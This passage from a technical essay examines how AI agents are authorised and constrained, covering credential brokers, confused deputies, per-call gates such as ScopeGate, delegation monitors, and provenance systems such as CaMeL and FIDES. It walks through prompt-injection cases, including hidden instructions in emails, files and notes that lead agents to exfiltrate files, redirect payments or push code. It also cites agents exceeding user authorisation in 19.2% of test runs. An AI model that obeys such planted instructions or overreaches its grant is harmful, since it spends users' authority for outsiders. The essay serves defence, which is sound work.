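Hartman argues that somebody who steers the agent at that point gets only the token for the performance figures, and can't reach the database or the messaging service because the credentials for those don't exist yet. This is true of somebody who has only stolen the token. Somebody who still controls the agent can make it request the database credential next, and it will probably get it because querying the database is part of its job. The secret manager is then the confused deputy, because it uses its authority to issue credentials on behalf of an outsider who has no such authority.

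Checking the agent's description of its task helps only a little, because the agent writes the description. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or is following an outsider's instructions, can still submit a request that looks normal. Hartman's system would require a person to approve riskier requests, which brings back the problem of people approving nearly everything.

A series of requests can also cause harm even when each request is harmless on its own. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed in June 2025, let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant collect company files and send them out through Microsoft's own web domains. Copilot had permission for every step, according to Auth0, so a secret manager that considered each step separately would have approved them all.

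Hartman also suggests planting fake credentials where an agent might find them. If the agent tries one, the system revokes all the agent's real credentials and alerts security staff. This could catch an agent that looks for keys outside its sandbox, but not one that misuses a key it obtained in the normal way.

### A broker keeps the key but still uses it

Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends running a proxy outside the agent's environment to add the key to outgoing requests. Vercel, a hosting company, does this for customers who run Claude agents in its sandboxes. Vercel says a compromised sandbox can't extract the key or use it to act on other sessions. This claim doesn't cover the sandbox's own session, where code can still use the key.

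An agent using a broker chooses the service, the operation and the values, and the broker supplies the permission. Hardy's compiler had the same arrangement with its customers. A broker with many keys also resembles a deputy that lets its clients pick capabilities from a table by name.

When Hartman's agent queries the database to check that a system is healthy, the broker should add the key. The broker becomes a confused deputy when the same agent sends a query for an outsider, or for some purpose of its own, and the broker adds the key because it can't tell the two queries apart. The outsider may then get the data without stealing the key.

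Anthropic changed Managed Agents to keep customers' OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credentials from the vault and makes the call. Anthropic had considered leaving tokens in the sandbox and giving them narrower permissions, but thought this relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, given how quickly its models were improving.

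That is a good reason to move the tokens, but the same risk applies to the proxy. If a clever agent can find an unexpected use for a limited token, it can find the same use through a proxy that accepts the same requests. The proxy prevents anyone from using the token elsewhere or after the session has ended, but the token's permissions still need to be narrow.

### How Anthropic's GitHub proxy works

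Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a broker that checks more than the agent's identity. It serves the web version of Claude Code, which works on a user's GitHub projects from a sandbox on Anthropic's computers. Developers use a program called git to download code from GitHub and to upload, or "push", their changes to it. When the agent runs git, this happens:

1. Git sends its request to the proxy, along with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
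2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request. If the request is a push, the proxy checks which branch, or separate line of work on the project, it would change.
3. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request.

GitHub then decides what to allow based on the user's token. Suppose Maria asks the agent to fix a bug, and the code contains a hidden instruction to overwrite the project's main branch. If Maria has permission to do that, GitHub would accept the push. The proxy refuses it because the session is working on a different branch. This session information, which GitHub lacks, lets the proxy limit the agent's use of Maria's authority to the job she started.

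Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists the current limits. A push can change only the session's current working branch, but downloading code and working with pull requests are not restricted to that branch. Requests to GitHub's API, which the agent uses for tasks like reading bug reports, can reach only repositories attached to the session. The proxy works independently of the sandbox's network setting, so the agent can still reach GitHub after a user turns off network access.

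The documented push check covers only where the code goes, so a steered agent can still push harmful code to its own branch. Somebody has to notice that code before the project merges it, so GitHub's own protection for the main branch, which can require another person's approval, is still necessary.

It is less clear which repositories a session can reach. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can access any repository visible to the connected GitHub account, and tells companies to restrict access on GitHub itself. This seems to conflict with the limit to attached repositories. Perhaps a user can attach any repository the account can see, or the limit applies to fewer kinds of request than the warning. A company should assume the broader access until it has tested the narrower limit.

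If a user turns on automatic fixes, Claude can reply to reviewers through the user's GitHub account. Some projects have automation that runs when somebody comments and can even change live systems. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger it. The automation would then be a second confused deputy, because it would act on the user's apparent authority when an agent wrote the comment. Anthropic labels these replies as coming from Claude Code, which helps human reviewers but not a program that doesn't check the label.

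Users can also bypass the protection by putting their own GitHub token in the environment's settings. Claude Code passes that token unchanged into the sandbox, where any command the agent runs can read it. Anthropic has since extended the broker to other services' keys on its Pro and Max plans, but not yet on the Team and Enterprise plans that businesses use.

### An approved address and a stranger's key

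Checking only a request's destination failed in another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, which does office work in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork's network proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product couldn't work without them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain both instructions and the attacker's Anthropic key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

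In this case, none of the user's keys leaked, and no broker added one. The agent acted for whoever had written the malicious file, using the user's permission to read the files and the proxy's permission to contact Anthropic. Nothing checked whose account would receive the upload. Anthropic now has a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token, so uploads can go only to the user's account.

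Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy can identify where a request started, which is a simple form of provenance. But code in the virtual machine can more easily interfere with a check that runs there. According to Anthropic, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of the machine.

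Anthropic now compares each entry on its list of approved addresses to "a capability grant", because an agent that can reach an address can use every function there. It used to think of the entries as safe destinations. Hardy's capabilities were narrower, and a proxy could get closer to them by approving specific combinations of address, account and operation.

### All the keys in one place

A broker is an attractive target because it collects credentials that would otherwise be scattered. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to send requests to AI models and that holds their keys for dozens of services. Hartman reports that the campaign affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He uses it to argue for short-lived credentials, but it also shows the risk of using brokers, because LiteLLM stood between programs and their keys much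 as a broker does.

Hartman proposes separating the part that approves requests from the part that creates credentials, so that breaking into one isn't enough to obtain credentials. This works against an intruder who can only send requests to the part that creates credentials. But an intruder who controls that part could ignore the rule requiring signed approvals, because the same program enforces the rule and can create the credentials.

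Anthropic found that its standard isolation software held up well, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. A new broker is also custom software, but it is probably safer than giving every agent its own long-lived keys, since a company can guard one program more closely than hundreds of sandboxes. The company still needs to be able to replace all the broker's keys quickly if somebody breaks in.

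### One hour or two minutes

A short life is the simplest limit on a stolen credential. Suppose a task takes two minutes, and halfway through it the agent reveals its credential to somebody who can make ten requests a second. The table compares a credential that lasts an hour with one that lasts only as long as the task:

| | One-hour credential | Two-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| Time left when it leaks | 59 minutes | 1 minute |
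| Requests the thief can make | 35,400 | 600 |
| Time it remains valid after the task | 58 minutes | None |
| Valid credentials near the end of an hour of such tasks, run one after another | 30 | 1 |

The shorter credential reduces the time a thief has to use it by a factor of 59. Either it or the one-hour credential would be useless to somebody who found it in a log the next morning. Neither limit does much to stop a program that acts immediately, since 600 requests may be enough to copy a customer list and one may be enough to delete it.

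The table also assumes that the thief can't get another credential. If the secret manager renews credentials automatically, a steered agent effectively has access for the whole session. Very short credential lifetimes also have practical limits. A three-minute task would outlast a 60-second credential and need another. AWS has traditionally issued role credentials for at least fifteen minutes, so Hartman's 60-second AWS token would need some additional way to end access.

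Limiting what an agent can do with a credential helps even while the credential is valid. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a proxy whose policy lets an agent read from GitHub's API but blocks it from creating, changing or deleting anything. An agent steered by an attacker can still read whatever the token covers but can't change it through the API. Also restricting the credential to one destination, as MCP does when a token names its recipient, leaves a thief much less to use.

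### Tokens that need a private key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has a copy. Two IETF standards change this by tying the token to a private key, which the client uses to prove its identity but never sends.

RFC 8705, published in 2020, describes how to tie a token to a client's certificate. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the token. When the client opens an encrypted connection to the service, it presents the certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The service then checks that the certificate matches the fingerprint. Somebody who copies the token but not the key can't open a connection with that certificate.

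RFC 9449, published in 2023 and known as DPoP, puts the proof in the request instead, which is easier where other machines handle the encrypted connection. The client signs a new proof for each request:

proof = *S*(*k*, method, address, time, serial number, *H*(token))

Here *S* is a signature function, *k* is the private key and *H* is a hash function like the one used to fingerprint approvals. The method is the type of request, such as reading or deleting. The token contains a fingerprint of the public key paired with *k*. The service checks the signature against that public key, and checks that the method and address match the request it received. It also rejects old proofs, and can record serial numbers to prevent reuse.

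A DPoP proof doesn't cover the contents of the request. A payment of 40 euros and one of 400 euros, sent to the same address with the same method, need the same kind of proof, so DPoP doesn't replace dynamic linking. Both standards also depend on the service to make the checks, because a copied token works if the service skips them.

Hartman's design uses DPoP, which would make a token copied from one of his agents useless elsewhere. But if the private key is in the sandbox, a steered agent can sign its own requests with it. Moving the key to a broker protects it from copying, but the agent can still misuse the token by asking the broker to sign.

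### Proving which agent is asking

A secret manager has to authenticate an agent before giving it a secret. If the agent uses a password for this, that password is another secret the company has to protect. Workload identity avoids the need for a password by identifying a program from the environment it runs in. Hartman recommends SPIFFE, a standard under which each agent receives a certificate tied to its environment and has to requalify for it periodically.

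According to Anthropic's documentation for companies that run Claude sessions on their own machines, each session has a token that proves Anthropic issued it for that session in that environment and shows how the session began. The token doesn't prove which program is presenting it. Any code Claude runs can read and use the token, as can any tool or MCP server that the session starts. Anthropic therefore advises companies to base permissions on what one coding session needs, not on everything its user can do.

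Separate identities still make agents easier to control. Cowork gives each virtual machine a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026. With these, a company could block one misbehaving agent and trace each logged action to the agent that took it.

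The service also needs to know which person the agent is working for. When Mistral's coding agent changes a repository, it has either the user's permissions or those of Mistral's GitHub app, whichever are narrower, according to the company's *GitHub repositories and permissions*. The same rule would have stopped the employee who asked a company's agent for everyone's salaries, but it would not stop an outsider who steers an agent working for the payroll manager.

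## Checking every tool call against what was granted

An outsider who steers the payroll manager's agent can use every permission the manager has. Suppose the outsider sends an email that gets the agent to change the bank account that receives one employee's salary. The manager is allowed to change these accounts, the agent is allowed to act for the manager, and the credential is valid. Only the account number is wrong, so a check has to examine that number to stop the change.

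### Choosing tools and checking calls

Companies usually decide in advance which tools an agent can call. An agent without a payment tool can't make payments, even if someone misleads it. But an agent that needs the tool for its work can normally use it for any account and any amount. Per-call authorisation means separately checking, before each call runs, whether this requester may run this operation with these values. Checking only the format of the values isn't enough, because a stranger's account number has the same format as an employee's.

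Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's choice of tool is only a proposal. The model may have based that choice on the user's request, the company's instructions or a web page, and a valid credential doesn't show which. They want limits at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which values it may use, how much of the result the model gets back, and what it can pass on to another agent.

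*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested several models and agent programs and found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning didn't consistently lower that rate.

AWS now sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the customer's rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS, the gateway blocks every request unless a rule allows it, but covers only the calls that pass through it. A rule can test the user's identity and role, as well as values such as an amount or a region.

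### An audit of three toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic found in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) that popular toolkits for building agents don't provide such a check by default. (The "capability gates" are lists of available tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) He audited the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each, he examined whether ordinary code compares the actual values in the model's proposed call with a policy and, if the comparison fails, refuses the call before anything happens.

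He named the exact version of each toolkit, so anyone can repeat the reading. A commit is a saved state of a project's code.

| Toolkit | Version examined | What it checks by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | The tool exists and the values usually have the right form |
| LlamaIndex | Version 0.14.23 | The tool exists |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | The action is on a fixed list and the customer's Stripe key permits it |

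None of them checks whether the values are allowed. The Stripe toolkit, for example, passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add a check themselves, and LangChain has a component that asks a person first, so the fault arises only when a developer gives an agent a tool that changes something and relies on the defaults. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present his findings as vulnerabilities, and he didn't examine Stripe's own servers, which may check more.

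Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar result for LangGraph and two other toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph and read the code of the other two. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind, but the code is public and the two audits agree about LangGraph, the only toolkit both covered.

A toolkit has no information about which accounts a company trusts, so it can't supply the rule. It could, however, block a payment tool from running until the developer supplies one. AWS's web console similarly requires a customer to name the gateway that may run a function.

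### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate, ScopeGate, that sits between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. It applies a policy written by the company that runs the agent, in this order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorisation.** Each restricted value, such as an account or a web address, must be on the policy's list of allowed values.
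3. **Money limit.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Protection against repeats.** Where the policy requires it, the surrounding software must supply a key that identifies the request, so that a payment service can recognise a second copy.
5. **Default refusal.** The gate allows a call only if it has passed every other stage, and it treats any error as a refusal.

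Suppose a shop's policy lists one verified account for receiving its takings. The agent reads a message asking it to change the account and proposes a call with the new number. The call passes the first stage because the policy lists the tool, but the gate blocks it at the second stage because the new number isn't listed, so the tool never runs. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through LangChain's normal path, the call changed the account in a simulated shop.

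The published procedure has gaps a company would need to fill. The money limit applies to each call separately, and the fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so ten refunds with ten different keys could all pass unless another program keeps a running total. The procedure also doesn't check who is asking. That works for a shop with its own policy, but if one policy listed the accounts of two shops, an agent working for one could send money to the other. AWS introduced the external ID to prevent a similar mistake.

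ScopeGate allowed no unauthorised calls in 48 fixed tests with altered names, wrong types and odd amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then gave another model 40 attempts to get past the gate and explained each refusal to it. The gate refused all 29 unauthorised calls. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

These results establish very little about how ScopeGate would perform in a real company. Its designer wrote the fixed tests and the policies, and a program that compares values with a list ought to refuse values that aren't on it. The tests are more useful for finding programming mistakes, and they did find one in an earlier version's money check. Ten harmless calls are also far too few to measure wrong refusals. A gate that wrongly refused one harmless call in five would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the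 time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Real companies also have lists that go out of date, which the tests didn't cover.

### Where a read-only grant disappears

A limit can get lost when an agent delegates work. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents with their own tools and credentials. A user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance subagent, but not the read-only limit. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service carries out the request because it recognises the caller.

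The read-only grant existed only in the user's sentence and the orchestrator's understanding of it, and it was lost at the handover to the finance subagent. The subagent then used its own authority on behalf of whoever wrote the message, and nothing compared the payment with the user's request. A gate like ScopeGate would stop the payment if the recipient were not on its list. But if the message asked for an early payment to a regular supplier, every value would pass the gate's checks, and only the original grant would show that the user hadn't asked for a payment.

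### Keeping each grant inside its parent

Attenuation keeps the limit in place by making it part of what one agent gives another. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that does this outside the model. Each grant names its holder and has a purpose *p*, a set *L* of kinds of data, a set *O* of operations, a set *S* of destinations and a number *d*, which limits how many more times agents can pass it on. An agent can create a child grant, marked here with a prime, only if

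*p*′ lies within *p*, *L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S* and *d*′ < *d*.

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second. The child must satisfy all five conditions, so an agent can't give up one permission to gain another.

In their example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a subagent. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its clauses to an outside website.

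| | Orchestrator's grant | Formatter's grant | A grant the monitor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses | Confidential clauses |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user, internal systems | The user | The user, an outside website |

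The last grant fails because the orchestrator never had permission to send anything to that website. In the invoice example, the monitor would likewise refuse to create a payment grant from a read-only grant.

When a subagent calls a tool, the monitor checks that the subagent holds the grant and that the call's purpose, data, operation and destination are all within it. Every grant further up the chain must also still be active. If the user cancels the task, all grants derived from it stop working, including any held by a subagent that hasn't started yet.

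DelegateGuard keeps the grants in one central table. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes signed tokens instead. An agent that passes on a permission signs a new token, and the program that receives a request checks the whole chain of tokens back to the original grant. It checks that every signature is valid, that no token grants more than the one before it, and that nobody has withdrawn any part of the chain. It repeats these checks for every request, because a permission could be withdrawn between an earlier check and its use.

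Attenuation fails if a subagent has another source of authority. The finance subagent in the invoice example had its own credential, so it could ignore a read-only grant and pay anyway. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore require every tool call, message and stored note to go through the monitor, and recommend network rules that stop agents from connecting to anything directly.

### What DelegateGuard's tests measured

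The main test set combines five kinds of office work, three places where an outsider's instruction can appear, and three kinds of overreach: sending data outside, creating a grant that is too wide, and acting after the user has cancelled. This makes 45 attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. DelegateGuard blocked every attack and allowed every harmless action. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation of the rule would do the same, because every attack required something outside the grant.

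In tests, one small open model attempted the action the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and another did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of these attempts.

In a harder test, one of these models worked over several turns and could try again after a refusal. It leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked tasks (84%) without restrictions and in nine (20%) with DelegateGuard. With DelegateGuard, it also completed all 45 harmless tasks.

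All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post a public comment. If the agent puts a secret in the comment, the secret goes to an approved destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores content can't prevent this. A harmless comment and one containing a secret have the same holder, purpose, operation and destination, so the monitor has to treat them alike. Tyler Close makes the same kind of argument about access lists.

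A comparison using scripted agents produced these results:

| Defence | Attacked tasks that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Block any message that contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

A fixed list of approved destinations leaked no more often than DelegateGuard and is much simpler. But DelegateGuard refused ten further cases that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination. A company whose agents rarely delegate could reasonably start with the list.

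The designers wrote these tests too, and used models far weaker than current ones. In what may be their most useful experiment, they deliberately made the first grant too wide by adding a single outside address for convenience, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard still blocked the 15 that depended on a cancelled grant.

### Recording who acts for whom

The service at the end of a chain also needs to know whom the agent is working for. The OAuth standard for this, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), describes how a program that has received a token can trade it at the authorisation server for a new one that works at the next service. The program submits a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for, and can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will act.

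If Maria's agent submits only the subject token, the new token identifies only Maria, so the next service can't distinguish the agent from her. The standard calls this impersonation. If the agent also submits the actor token, the server can support delegation by issuing a token that names Maria as the subject and the agent in a field called `act`. Another field, `may_act`, can identify in advance who is allowed to act for her.

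Later token exchanges can record earlier actors inside the `act` field. In the invoice example, the payment service could receive a token with Maria as the subject, the finance subagent as the current actor and the orchestrator as an earlier actor. Under the standard, the service should base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. This is sensible because a list of callers doesn't show which of them chose the payment.

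It also means the record wouldn't stop the payment by itself. If Maria can pay invoices and the finance subagent can act for her, the token looks normal. The service would refuse the payment only if somebody had limited the token to reading. An agent can request narrower permissions during an exchange, but Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that the standard doesn't define how permissions shrink at each step. Cancelling the old token also doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, whereas DelegateGuard withdraws every grant derived from a cancelled grant.

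Several proposals to the IETF are meant to make these records more consistent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a single way to represent actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors. A verified chain would be harder to falsify, which would help in an investigation, but the permissions would still need to be narrowed separately.

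### Harmless calls in harmful combinations

Per-call checks also miss leaks like EchoLeak, in which the agent has permission for every step.

Muruaga's system records the kinds of action an agent has taken during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential documents and sending email outside the company. The company defines these combinations in advance. Muruaga wrote them for the office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. Each area needed three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer sequences.

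On another test set, InjecAgent, the rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair from the rules, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The rules were much weaker against attacks that needed only one permitted action, 60.4% of which succeeded. Stopping those attacks requires a check on values, like ScopeGate's, so the two methods work better together.

Muruaga also measured how much less useful the system made the agent, which many designers of such systems report only for a handful of harmless tasks. He ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack three times each. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved them. With approvals, completion of office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%, while travel tasks were essentially unaffected.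 A company might accept that loss for an agent that handles payments, but probably not for one that only drafts replies.

### Who writes the rules

The main objection to all of these systems is that somebody has to write the rules. An instruction like "Triage these tickets" states a goal, but the user may not know which files and tools the work will require. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that attenuation stops a grant from widening but can't establish which permissions a request needs. According to *MetaPermit* (2026), rules written in advance work poorly for open-ended tasks, while rules written by a model can differ between two runs of nearly the same task. It cites Conseca, an earlier system that had a model write a new policy for each task and achieved 60% usefulness on 20 tasks.

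Asking users to write the rules doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software experience. Some of them set a standing rule for each of four kinds of consequence, then supervised an agent through a simulated day. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the agent still carried out 148 actions that went too far, and people had individually approved 133 of them. The group with standing rules approved such actions more often than the groups without standing rules.

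Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, offer the most developed reply. A model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. Ordinary code checks every call against that policy. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

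*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Anything else needs approval. This is the containment rule again, applied to one agent over time instead of to a chain of agents.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent therefore needs new permissions to read mail and post to Slack, and these require approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the drafting model narrows the posting permission to that recipient, and the solver accepts the change. One of the messages, however, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into drafting a permission to do so, the solver detects that the new permission widens the policy and sends it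 for approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without a substantial loss of usefulness. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval, so a human approver would have fairly little to review. But Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% by approving every widening automatically, to represent a careless user. That figure therefore came from the quality of the model's drafts, not from the solver's guarantee. With the guarantee in force, the result depends on the approver, who has to distinguish Alice's legitimate request from the stranger's when both arrive by email.

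*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies and for allowing policy updates that may loosen restrictions after the agent reads hostile material. The solver addresses the second problem if someone actually reviews the updates that widen permissions, but it can't verify that the initial policy was correct.

### Why a model can't write its own limits

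If an agent's model could add accounts to the list of approved recipients, a message that got it to pay a stranger could also get it to add the stranger first. The gate would then check the payment against a list altered by the same deception, and allow it. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular. He also rules out any policy that comes directly or indirectly from a model's output, even one drafted before the agent starts work.

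That stricter rule would exclude Progent and AWS's service for turning plain-language descriptions into formal rules. It seems stricter than his argument requires. A draft made before the agent reads outside material can be wrong, but outsiders can't have used that material to influence it. *ActGov* (2026) takes a middle course: a model proposes policies and summarises the situation in fixed categories, while executable rules make the decision. The model can still miscategorise something, so this reduces its influence without removing it.

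The approver is the weak point in these compromises, because people readily approve what an agent asks for. A company can rely less on approval by setting some limits that a model's draft rules can't change. Progent applies general policies before the ones written for a task, and the task's policies can't allow a call that the general ones forbid. The payroll manager's company could take its list of salary accounts from records that employees update through a separate login, and forbid payments to any other account. A model could then draft narrower rules for each task, and a misleading email couldn't redirect anyone's salary even if the draft allowed it.

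## Tracking where an instruction or a value came from

Permission to make payments doesn't show who chose a particular payment. Suppose a manager asks an agent to settle the supplier invoices due this week, and the agent follows an instruction in an email to pay a regular supplier a month early. The call can pass every check on permissions and values, even though whoever wrote the email chose the payment. To catch this, the system must also track the instruction's provenance, or where it came from.

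Siu and colleagues illustrate this with a file deletion. The tool call is identical whether the user asked for a clean-up or an outsider planted the instruction. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which input the agent followed and where that input came from. Ordinary software can record where each input came from as it arrives, but nobody can directly observe which one the agent followed, because that happens inside a neural network. Most designs therefore treat anything a model has read as a possible influence on what it does next. This is safe, but it causes many of the problems described below.

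### Labels that travel with data

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, traces the approach back to Dorothy Denning's work on information flow in 1976. The system labels each piece of data, gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere important. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a mixture of the two counts as untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers email for Alex. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a message of his own. A reply based on both emails gets the label

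{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. There is no attacker in this example. The agent would simply have used Alex's access for somebody who lacked it.

### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools. The first model refers to the second model's results by placeholders, such as "summary 1", and ordinary code fills in the contents.

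In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose Maria asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The reading model has to get the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can change where the document goes. The plan will use a false address even though the planning model never sees it.

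The researchers' own system, CaMeL, adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan and keeps track of each value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For Maria's request, the steps are roughly these:

1. The planning model, which has seen only Maria's request, writes a short program. The program finds the notes, gets the document's name and Bob's address from them, fetches the document and emails it.
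2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them with their source.
3. The reading model extracts the name and the address. The interpreter records that both came from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document and notes who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags and values against the policy for that tool.

CaMeL's designers call the tags "capabilities", but the tags only describe a value and don't give access to anything, so they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense. Under a policy like the one Willison describes, the recipient must be an address that Maria already trusts, or she has to approve it:

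| Address in the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bob's usual address, which Maria trusts | The email goes out |
| A stranger's address | Maria has to approve it |
| Bob's new address, which Maria hasn't used before | Maria has to approve it |

The tag shows that the address came from the notes, but not whether it is Bob's. Meta's recovery tool had the same difficulty with owners who had lost their old mailboxes.

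CaMeL also protects the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside text can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new step. If the program contains no payment, nothing in the notes can cause one. Outside text can still supply bad values to the planned steps, and only the policies guard against that. In Maria's case, the document's name also came from the notes, so a policy that checks only the recipient could let the wrong document go to Bob. A second policy, on who may read the document, would stop this if Bob isn't allowed to see it.

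### How CaMeL performed on AgentDojo

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran CaMeL and an undefended agent on the AgentDojo tests with three recent models. The attack figures are for whichever group of attacks worked best in each case:

| | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, no defence | 48.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Successful attacks, CaMeL | 0.3% | 28.1% | 36.1% |
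| Tasks completed, no defence | 62.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Tasks completed, CaMeL | 35.1% | 60.0% | 57.0% |

This is a large improvement, but it falls well short of the claim in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that CaMeL can resist nearly all known exploits. Schmidt Sciences supports Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, one of CaMeL's designers. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports instead that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both results come from teams that set CaMeL up themselves to compare it with their own systems, so neither settles how well it works.

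*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) helps explain the lost tasks. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, when it enforced no policies on values, but only 4 to 6 with policies. Most of the loss therefore came from the policies, not from dividing the work between two models.

### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

CaMeL's planning model writes its program before the agent reads any data, so it can't add steps in response to what the agent finds. That rules out requests like "do the tasks in Alice's email". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes.

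FIDES labels messages, tool results and individual values for both integrity and confidentiality. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a second model that has no tools answer a question about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted.

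Two main policies use these labels. A tool that does something consequential runs only if the decision to call it, and its values, are trusted. A tool that sends data runs only if

*R* ⊆ *S*,

where *R* is the set of people who will receive the data and *S* is the set of people allowed to read it. A developer can combine the policies or require only one of them. For an email, for example, the recipient might have to come from a trusted source while the text could come from a web search.

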